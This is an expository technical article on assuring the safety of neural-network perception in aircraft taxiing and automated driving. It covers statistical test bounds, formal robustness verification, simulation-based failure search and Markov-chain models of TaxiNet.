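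Designers of large passenger aircraft work to a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without such a failure to support this target at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. At one image a second, 11,108 images cover about three hours of taxiing. Three hours without a failure would show, at the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one an hour.

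The comparison is a little unfair to neural networks, since nobody demonstrates such a rate for ordinary flight software by testing either. Developers of ordinary software rely on traceable requirements and structural coverage, which are much less useful for a learned component. Developers of a learned component can also add a second system that catches its errors, so that the component itself may fail more often. This reduces the test data needed, but the developers then have to show that the two systems do not fail together.

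### Bounds that use the training data

Hoeffding's bound applies only if the developers fixed the network before looking at the test images. It does not apply to the training images, because the training program adjusted the weights to fit them. A network that had memorised the training images could score perfectly on them and still fail on new ones.

Learning theory offers generalisation bounds for this case. They limit the gap between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate for all the networks that training could have produced. If there are $N$ possible networks, the simplest bound is

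$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

If a computer stores each of TinyTaxiNet's 2,290 adjustable numbers in 32 bits, there are $N = 2^{73{,}280}$ possible networks, and $\ln N$ is about 50,800. With 11,108 training images, the margin is 151 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 1.3 points would require about 153 million images, or more than 130 billion for a network with two million adjustable numbers. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible network, including those that only memorise their training images.

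More refined bounds use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Galibert and colleagues tried several on aviation tasks and obtained precise limits for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse network.

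In a joint report in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, examined how such guarantees might be used. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains where they fit in the development process. Developers use training and validation data to choose one network, then evaluate it on a separate test set. The safety assessment takes into account the performance guarantee, the failures they find, and runtime monitoring and filtering of the network's output. The guarantee holds only if images in operation follow the distribution specified during development, so the aircraft needs a way to detect images that do not.

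Cima and colleagues also warn that developers can invalidate the guarantee by evaluating many networks on the same test set. If a team picks 100 networks in advance and tests them all on 11,108 images, the margin has to widen only from 1.3 to 1.9 points to hold for all of them at once. If the team looks at the test errors, retrains, and tests again, the wider margin is no longer guaranteed to hold, because each new network also depends on the test images.

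### Four premises behind an operational failure rate

A developer who predicts the error rate in operation from a test score must assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in operation, that they are independent, that their labels are correct, and that the network on board is the one the team tested. If all four assumptions hold, the error rate in operation will be within the calculated margin of the test score. Any of them can fail, and a larger test set of the same kind would not correct most of these failures.

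A test score reliably estimates the error rate in operation only if the test data come from the same distribution as the data the system will see in use. Suppose 2% of landings take place in haze and the test set contains none. In the worst case the detector fails in all of them, and the error rate in operation is about two percentage points higher than the test score. Testing on a million more clear-air images would not reduce this gap. The developer can test in haze, or forbid the system's use in haze and show that something on board recognises it. Conditions also change after the test, for instance when an airport repaints its markings or a camera lens gets scratched.

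**Independent samples.** At ten images a second, an hour of video contains 36,000 images, but neighbouring images show nearly the same scene, so errors tend to come in runs. Cappi and colleagues raise the same concern about rendering thousands of views of one runway. A standard correction replaces the number of images $n$ with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in each group, such as one runway or one drive, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within a group. LARD's 2,221 rendered test images come from 79 runways, about 28 for each. If errors on these images were independent, Hoeffding's margin would be 2.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, the images give about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the margin is about 5.5 points. If errors depend entirely on the runway, the effective sample size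 is 79, and the margin is 15 points. A team with a limited budget therefore learns more from new runways than from new views of old ones. It should also keep each place entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, as Bougacha and colleagues did with their airports.

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate can be off by up to one percentage point in either direction. A test meant to support a very low error rate therefore needs labels with an even lower error rate. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues began with a public database of runway corners whose positions were often several metres off, which would have made the labels unusable. They corrected the positions separately for each image source, using a network they had trained on 500 hand-labelled images of runway markings. This is a reasonable solution, but one network helped produce the labels for testing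 another. If both misjudge the same worn markings, the test may count the error as a correct result.

Test results apply directly only to the network that was tested, and the network on the vehicle often differs because engineers have converted it to run on smaller hardware or retrained it to fix a fault. Comparing the two versions can show that much of the test evidence still applies. If they give different answers in 0.1% of images, their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The team can count these disagreements on unlabelled images, which are cheap. The difference may be tiny after conversion but large after retraining, and even 0.1 percentage points is far too much for a claim about failures that occur once in a million hours.

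Even with all four premises in place, the result is a rate of wrong estimates, not of accidents.

### Proving safety by driving

Road tests of the whole vehicle measure accidents directly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

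Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, a test with a good chance of demonstrating the improvement needs about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale, and need other methods as well. The result also depends on the premises about distribution and unchanged software. Miles on dry suburban roads are weak evidence of safety in a snowy city, and some of the miles driven before a software update may no longer count.

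Defenders of road testing can reply that engineers already have results from simulation, test tracks and earlier versions, and can include them using Bayesian statistics. Suppose their belief about the death rate, before any road test, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1/\beta$ deaths per mile. After $n$ miles without a death, the 95% upper limit is about $3/(\beta+n)$, so the earlier evidence counts as $\beta$ miles already driven without a death. If the engineers expect half a death per 100 million miles, $\beta$ is 200 million, and 75 million miles of driving without a death are enough.

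Fewer test miles are enough only if the initial belief is justified. In this example, that belief makes up almost three-quarters of the evidence, and anyone who does not share it has no reason to accept the conclusion. Road tests are more persuasive when used to rule out very unsafe cars, because this takes fewer miles and much less trust in earlier evidence. A car with ten times the death rate of human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 27.5 million miles without a death.

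Another reply is to use simulation to concentrate on rare events. Suppose a detector fails only when a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothing coincide. This combination occurs in one trip in 100,000, and the detector fails in 1% of those trips. The overall failure rate is therefore one in ten million trips, and with ordinary sampling, 30 million simulated trips would produce about three failures. If the team simulates only this combination, 1,000 trips produce about ten failures. Dividing the resulting 1% failure rate by 100,000 gives the overall rate.

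This method, called importance sampling, is mathematically sound and can save a great deal of computing. But the team has to know how often the combination occurs on real roads, and if its figure is ten times too low, so is the estimated failure rate. The rendered glare also has to affect the detector as real glare does. The estimate leaves out failures in any combination that the team never simulated.

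## Robustness to changed images

A test image is one of many that the camera could have taken at almost the same place and time. Slightly more sensor noise would have changed every pixel, and a test on the original image does not show what the network would output for the noisier one. A network is robust if small or specified changes to an image do not change its output beyond a stated limit. For some networks, software called a verifier can prove this for every change within a range, which no finite number of tests can do.

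### Defining the property

A centre-line regressor $f$ is locally robust at an image $x_0$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x_0)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The expression $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 (about five grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255) and $\delta$ is 0.5 m. The regressor is then robust at $x_0$ if changing each pixel by up to 0.02 never moves the estimate by more than 0.5 m.

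The definition compares the output for the changed image with the output for the original, not with the correct answer. A regressor that outputs zero for every image meets it perfectly but is useless, so developers still need labelled tests. They also have to choose which images to check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere. If an image of an aircraft is gradually changed into one of an empty taxiway, a tiny change must alter the class at some point.

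The property is harder to state for an object detector, because a small change can add a box, remove one, or alter which box has the highest confidence. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, avoid most of this by assuming that the image contains exactly one runway. Their detector is stable if its most confident box $b_1$ overlaps the true box well enough in every changed image:

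$$\min_{x\in\Omega(x_0)} \text{IoU}\big(b_1(x),\, b_{\text{true}}\big) \ge t$$

Here $\Omega(x_0)$ is the set of changed images, IoU is intersection over union, and $t$ is usually 0.5. The property does not limit the number of extra boxes, so a detector that also reported a non-existent runway could still pass.

### Noise, light and camera movement

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, define three simple kinds of change. Noise may alter each pixel separately by up to $\varepsilon$. A brightness change adds the same number $b$ to every pixel, and a contrast change stretches or shrinks every pixel's distance from a fixed grey value $\mu$:

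$$x = x_0 + b, \qquad x = \mu + c\,(x_0-\mu)$$

In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, noise can change each of the 1,024 pixel values independently, while a brightness change shifts them all by the same amount. A proof for noise of up to 0.1 therefore also covers every brightness change of up to 0.1, but a proof for brightness changes does not cover noise.

Tilting or turning the camera moves the whole picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for where each point of a flat scene, such as a runway or a road sign, appears after the camera moves. If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, a point at the centre of the image moves by $F\tan\psi$, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a turn of one degree moves the point by about five pixels, which can change the value of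 a pixel at the edge of a white line from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A noise limit large enough to include this change would also include almost every other image, and no useful network could be robust to all of them. Durand and colleagues therefore bound each pixel's value as a function of the camera angle and pass those bounds to a verifier.

### Deliberate attacks

A proof that covers every change of a given size also covers any attacker limited to changes of that size. But attackers in the physical world have different limits. They can repaint a sign completely but cannot alter the rest of the image.

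*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) summarises the early physical attacks. The first ones altered a whole stop sign, and later ones used a printed patch or patterned clothing to hide people from detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues found that the detector YOLOv2 failed to recognise altered stop signs in over 85% of video frames indoors. Outdoors, it missed them in 72.5% of frames with one kind of alteration and 63.5% with another.

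With a miss rate of 63.5%, a tracker that requires three detections in a row could still accept the sign, but late. If misses were independent, the tracker would need about 31 images on average. At ten images a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 43 m in that time.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercially available lane-centring system in closed loop, using 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. Alterations to the road surface succeeded in more than 97.5% of the scenarios and took 0.9 seconds on average, less time than most drivers need to react. The system tested is now several years old, so these rates do not apply to current ones.

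### How a verifier works

Consider a network that takes two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs an estimate $y$ in metres:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

The function $\max(0,z)$, called a ReLU, is one of the most common in image networks. When both pixels are 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 m. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.1, and the estimate must stay between 0.35 and 0.65 m.

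The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper limit at each step. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The estimate must therefore lie between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The upper limit is fine, but the lower one is too low to prove the requirement. It is also lower than necessary, because reaching it would require $x_1$ to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other.

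Linear relaxation avoids some of this waste by keeping the pixels in the formulas. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU is never above the straight line $0.5z+0.1$. Replacing $h_2$ with this line gives

$$y \ge x_1 - 0.5(x_1-x_2) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1+0.5x_2-0.1 \ge 0.3$$

The new limit is tighter but still does not prove the requirement. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If $x_1\le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y=x_1$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $y=x_2$. In both cases $y$ is at least 0.4, which proves the requirement.

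Verifiers repeat this procedure, called branch and bound, on thousands of neurons. They split only where the bounds do not settle the answer, but each split can double the number of cases. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (a changed image that breaks the requirement), or no answer when time runs out. *ROSAR* (2024), which examines a sonar detector, notes that the problem is NP-complete and calls it infeasible in most cases for detectors of realistic size.

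### Extending the proof to boxes

Cohen and colleagues first use an existing verifier to compute an interval for each of the four coordinates of the runway's bounding box. They then find the lowest intersection over union that any box within these intervals can have.

Suppose the true box is 20 by 20 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be up to 2 pixels off. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a shared area of at least 256 pixels and a combined area of at most 720, so it guarantees an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of only about 0.36. But these two extremes cannot occur together. The overlap only falls as an edge moves away from its true position, so the minimum can be found by checking only the boxes whose edges are all at the ends of their intervals. The smallest box, 16 by 16 pixels, has the lowest overlap, 256/400 or 0.64. The detector therefore passes at a threshold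 of 0.5, which ordinary interval arithmetic could not show.

The researchers tried both calculations on a small runway detector, using 40 LARD images of one airport. With noise of up to 0.0004, the exact calculation proved 97.2% of the boxes stable and the cruder one proved 25%. When they used plain interval bounds for the network itself, they could not prove any box stable. At twice the noise, even the best combination proved only 27.8% stable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level, far less than the noise of a real camera.

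The boxes were least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. This is partly because distant runways have smaller boxes, where the same 2-pixel error has a larger effect. On a box of 10 by 10 pixels, it reduces the worst overlap to 0.36. Cohen and colleagues also looked at a full landing system, in which a second network locates the runway's corners inside the box. An earlier study had verified such a network on all its test images only for noise of up to 0.00000001, so the combined guarantee is no stronger than that. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) addresses a similar system as a whole, from keypoint detection to the estimated pose.

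### Guarantees from random noise

Smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's neurons. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and combines the results. Chiang and colleagues take the median of each box coordinate, which is harder to distort than the mean. If the detector places an edge at pixel 100 in 99 copies and at pixel 1,000 in one, the mean is 109 but the median is 100.

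They measure the size of an attack as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the random noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ cannot move the median outside the range between these two percentiles of the original results:

$$\underline p=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma), \qquad \overline p=\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For an attack of size $\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the predicted left edge of a car is below pixel 98 in 16% of the copies and below pixel 103 in 84%, the median under attack stays between 98 and 103. Once every edge has such a range, checking 16 boxes gives the worst overlap.

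The number of boxes can differ between noisy copies of an image, so Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or class and fill the gaps with dummy values. The method treats the detector as a black box, including the step that removes duplicate boxes, and works with full-size detectors such as YOLOv3. But the guarantee is statistical, because it rests on a sample of noisy copies, and it applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one. The method also takes a lot of computation. According to *LipSSD* (2026), one smoothed detection took 2,000 runs of the network, so processing ten images a second would take 20,000 runs a second.

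The guarantee also covers only small attacks. Chiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 0.36 on the size of the change. Spread evenly over the 216,000 values in a TaxiNet image, a change of that size alters each value by a fifth of a grey level. A 20 by 20 pixel colour patch that changes every value by 0.5 has a size of about 17, so the guarantee does not cover the physical attacks on signs.

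### Airbus's runway object classifier

Elboher and colleagues verified a prototype classifier from Airbus meant to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and decides whether a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The images came from videos of aircraft in operation. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the researchers checked robustness only on those 1,145.

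Each query had a time limit of 6.25 hours, and each image had an overall limit of 80 hours. Because a network robust to a large change is also robust to a smaller one of the same kind, about 60% of the answers could be deduced, which saved time. The table gives results for brightness and noise on the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the overall limit, and for contrast on all 1,145.

| Change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
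|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the classifier handles changes in brightness and contrast better than noise, because outdoor light is hard to predict while engineers can partly reduce sensor noise. That is reasonable, but the noise test is more demanding. The verifier searches for the worst possible noise pattern across 1,024 pixels, which ordinary sensor noise would almost never produce. A counterexample in this test is therefore better evidence that the classifier is vulnerable to attack than that it would fail with a noisy camera. The brightness test is also easier than real conditions, because its formula omits the way bright areas saturate and lose detail in a real camera.

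### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, a competition with equal-cost hardware and fixed time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times with linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second in 2026. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 vision sets:

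| Task | Input (pixels) | Properties | Proved | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, VGG16 | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small YOLO detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 56 × 56 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 32 × 56 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

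Proofs are now possible even for a network as large as VGG16, which has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. The YOLO network is a cut-down version of a real detector. Its property requires only that at least one sufficiently confident box in the raw output, before duplicates are removed, still predicts the same object. *LipSSD*, from the same summer, still describes formal verification as not applicable to large detectors.

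The traffic-sign networks, whose weights or internal signals take only the values −1 and 1, show that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Two of the three networks classify over 95% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties. The proportions in the table are not failure rates, because organisers and contributors often leave out problems that are too easy.

Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy. In another of the 2026 sets, a network trained to withstand changes of two grey levels classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for eight grey levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

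Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The judges accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. Rounding causes some errors, because many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would give a regulator far better evidence than a verdict alone.

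### How far the guarantee reaches

All these proofs concern images close to ones the developers already have, so a network could be robust around every test image and still fail in fog. Fog that lightens dark tarmac pixels from 0.2 to 0.6 changes them by 0.4, eight times the noise level at which Elboher and colleagues could prove only 21% of images robust. Even the next image from a moving aircraft may be outside the range a proof covers, because the edges of the markings have shifted.

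Defenders of verification can answer that developers need not use noise limits to represent weather. The contrast formula already describes a uniform haze if $\mu$ is the brightness of the haze. Elboher and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.26, a dark grey, so their results do not cover haze. The same method would work with 0.8. Real fog looks thicker at a distance, so it would need a better formula. Durand and colleagues give formulas for camera movement that are exact if the scene is flat and nothing blocks the view. They applied these formulas to a runway classifier and found practical weaknesses.

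This approach works best for changes that a few numbers can describe. Durand and colleagues say that neither noise limits nor camera movement can represent lens flare or snow. One VNN-COMP set uses a generative network to produce a change that is hard to specify directly, but a proof that relies on the network is only as reliable as the images it generates. The ranges of change covered can also be tiny. For the indoor set with the moving camera, the contributors give examples of shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees.

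Verification is more convincing as a way to find weak regions. Cohen and colleagues found that their detector became unstable far from the runway, and they suggest retraining it or adding a safety net. A developer could also require a minimum distance at which the detector must be stable, but Cohen and colleagues leave this question open. The share of robust images is also a useful statistic. If the 1,097 images in the Airbus study were an independent sample, Hoeffding's bound would put the share of all images from the same source that are robust to brightness changes between 83% and 91%. Images from the same video are not independent, so the real margin is wider.

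A system can also check robustness in operation, on each image the camera takes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier* does this with little computation at runtime by calculating in advance how fast the network's output can change. If a regressor's output can change by at most 5 m for each unit of change in the image, a change of size 0.1 moves the estimate by at most 0.5 m for any image. The check therefore does not depend on test images, but it does not show that the estimate is right. In fog, a regressor can be wrong by 3 m and still pass, so the aircraft also needs a runtime monitor that recognises unfamiliar images.

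## From perception error to vehicle behaviour

Test scores and robustness proofs deal with single images, but a moving vehicle receives a sequence of them. The cause of a wrong estimate, such as a low sun, often lasts for many images, so the error does too. Meanwhile the vehicle moves, and its camera may soon capture views that were rare in the network's training data.

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how much worse TaxiNet performs on such views. They divided positions on the taxiway into five bands and checked whether the network's estimate fell in the correct one. It did for 84% of images taken within 1.6 m of the centre line, but for only 25% of those taken 4.8 to 8 m to the left. They attribute the good result near the line to training data that came mainly from aircraft following it. The overall accuracy of 62% is an average over all the bands, so it greatly overstates the network's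 accuracy when an aircraft has strayed far to the left.

A wrong estimate does not always make the vehicle fail. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) therefore computes which starting positions end in failure under the controller's own commands, and uses the result to find images that make the whole system fail. In a follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), TaxiNet mistook other runway markings for the centre line, which made the aircraft fail. On some runways, a similar view caused no failure at night because the centre-line lights helped the network.

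### Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification is a search for conditions in which a system violates a requirement. Engineers choose ranges for conditions such as the time of day. A program picks values from these ranges, and a simulator runs the whole system, including the controller, under those conditions. The program then calculates a margin, which measures how close the run came to a violation. If an aircraft must always stay within 1.5 m of the line it is meant to follow, a run with a largest deviation of 1.2 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one that reaches 4 m has a margin of −2.5 m. The program can then concentrate on conditions that produce small or negative margins.

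Fremont and colleagues applied this method to Boeing's system using the VerifAI toolkit and the X-Plane flight simulator. They varied the time of day, the weather, and the aircraft's starting heading, sideways position and distance along the runway. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the line and 30 degrees off course, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line, and it then had to stay within that distance.

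Random sampling was enough to find many failures. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates don't apply to ordinary taxiing, because few aircraft begin 8 m from the line.

Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes of error. The system consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. On clear days it performed poorly between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were bright. The aircraft's shadow was the cause, as the afternoon fluctuations disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator. Tyre marks had a negligible effect.

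They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using the same number as before.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. With the extra images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed by several metres there, and it performed worse elsewhere than with the other two new training sets. Adding failures to the training data can make overall performance worse. Adding 20% more images to the random-conditions training set raised the network's success rate from 82% to 85% when the new images also showed random conditions, but lowered it to 73% when they all showed the crossing.

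Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service. They also measured the improvement on the same runway and in the same simulator that supplied the new training images. A guided search is very good at finding faults, but finding none is only weak evidence of safety. If it finds no failure in 4,000 runs, the rule of three does not apply, because the runs are not independent random samples of operating conditions.

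### Estimating how often failures happen

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For the last task, engineers can extend importance sampling from a single rare combination of conditions to a search over many conditions by giving each run a weight. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in operation and $q(x)$ in the search, the failure probability is estimated from $n$ runs as

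$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose glare affects one landing in 1,000, but the search includes it in half of its 1,000 runs. Each run with glare then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each run without it has a weight of about 2. If 100 runs with glare fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 5,000 landings. A single failure without glare would add 2/1,000, ten times as much as those 100 failures. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the search also covers ordinary conditions well.

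*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes this weakness and a related one. If failures occur in two separate groups of conditions, a simple search can waste many runs on the harmless conditions between them. Its method first transforms the conditions with a generative model so that the search samples closer to both groups. The paper tests this method on simulated car racing and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the missing margin of error with an estimator whose error has a guaranteed limit for a finite number of runs.

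Moss and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by fitting a statistical model that predicts which conditions will cause a failure and how uncertain each prediction is. The method chooses new simulations where the prediction is uncertain, near the boundary between success and failure, and where failures are both predicted and likely in operation. It then estimates the failure probability from the fitted model, which is much faster to run than the simulator. By 2023 the method was supplementing certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Moss and colleagues tested it on a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach but not the weather. A failure in this test was one missed runway in one image, so the result is an error rate for the detector rather than a rate of bad landings.

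*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports applying such searches to a complete commercial system, an autonomous truck. In simulation, two methods found failures where ordinary random sampling found none. The researchers then looked for patterns shared by the disturbances that caused the failures, and for the moments when those disturbances mattered most. This helps engineers fix a common cause instead of studying hundreds of failures separately.

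### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Simulating thousands of runs takes time, and the simulated images may not look like real ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid generating images. They count how often TaxiNet confuses one position or heading with another, and use the resulting table, called a confusion matrix, in place of the camera and the network. This works for a network of any size, because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible outputs.

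Headings fall into three groups: straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the line), left and right. Of the 7,035 images with a straight heading, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives the first row of this table, and the other rows come from the remaining images in the same way.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
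|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second table does the same for the five position bands. The rest of the system follows fixed rules. The controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right, and each action moves it to a new band and heading. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program called a model checker can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, which happens when it is more than 8 m from the line, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the line.

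The first two steps can be worked out by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network estimates its position as central with probability 0.842, left with probability 0.010 and right with probability 0.148. The controller wrongly turns right if the estimate is "central, heading left", or if it is "left" with a heading of straight or left. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of a wrong right turn is

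$$0.842\times0.304 + 0.010\times(0.675+0.304) \approx 0.266$$

The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. The controller should turn left, but another right turn would break the 35-degree limit. The network estimates the position as central with probability 0.339 and as left with probability 0.001, so a second right turn has probability

$$0.339\times0.107 + 0.001\times(0.377+0.107) \approx 0.037$$

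The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.0098. A wrong left turn is much less dangerous. It happens less often, with probability 0.121, and the network then recognises the left heading 96% of the time, so the controller nearly always corrects it. The overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show this difference between left and right.

The aircraft can leave the taxiway at the third step if it turns the wrong way and then goes straight for two steps. The published model gives this a probability of about 0.009.

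These probabilities can help to compare two versions of a system or find which errors matter most, but they should not be read as accident rates. One wrong command moves the modelled aircraft into another band and turns it enough to change its heading group, whereas in the earlier calculation for the simulated Cessna, a single 2 m error caused a deviation of only 0.24 m. The model also cannot check Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, because its central band extends 1.6 m on each side.

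### Adding a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model to test a guard that checks the network's internal values against rules derived from its past errors. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%). When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops or enters a safe state.

On the accepted images, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The effect on the vehicle is larger. With the new tables, the calculated probability of a wrong first turn to the right falls from 0.266 to 0.237, and that of breaking the heading limit at the second step falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043. Most of this gain comes from one entry in the heading table, the chance of mistaking a right heading for a left one, which falls from 0.107 to 0.048. The position estimate is slightly worse with the guard for an aircraft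 right of the line, which the network places in the centre 37% of the time instead of 34%.

### When errors are not independent

The model draws an independent error for every image. On that assumption, the guard rejects ten images in a row with probability $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But the light from a low sun barely changes between images taken a second apart. Suppose 1% of taxi runs take place in light that makes the guard reject 95% of images, while its overall rejection rate is still 17.9%. The chance of ten rejections in a row is then at least 0.01 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.6%, which is almost 180,000 times higher.

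Stopping may be safe, but the model also assumes that capturing another image takes no time. An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s and capturing one image a second would travel 50 m during ten rejections.

Dependent errors also make the wrong turns more dangerous. In the hand calculation, the network had to misclassify a straight heading as left and then a right heading as left. If the two errors are independent, both occur with probability 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. If every condition that causes the second error also causes the first, both occur with probability 10.7%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but the probability of breaking the heading limit at the second step rises from about 1% to about 3%.

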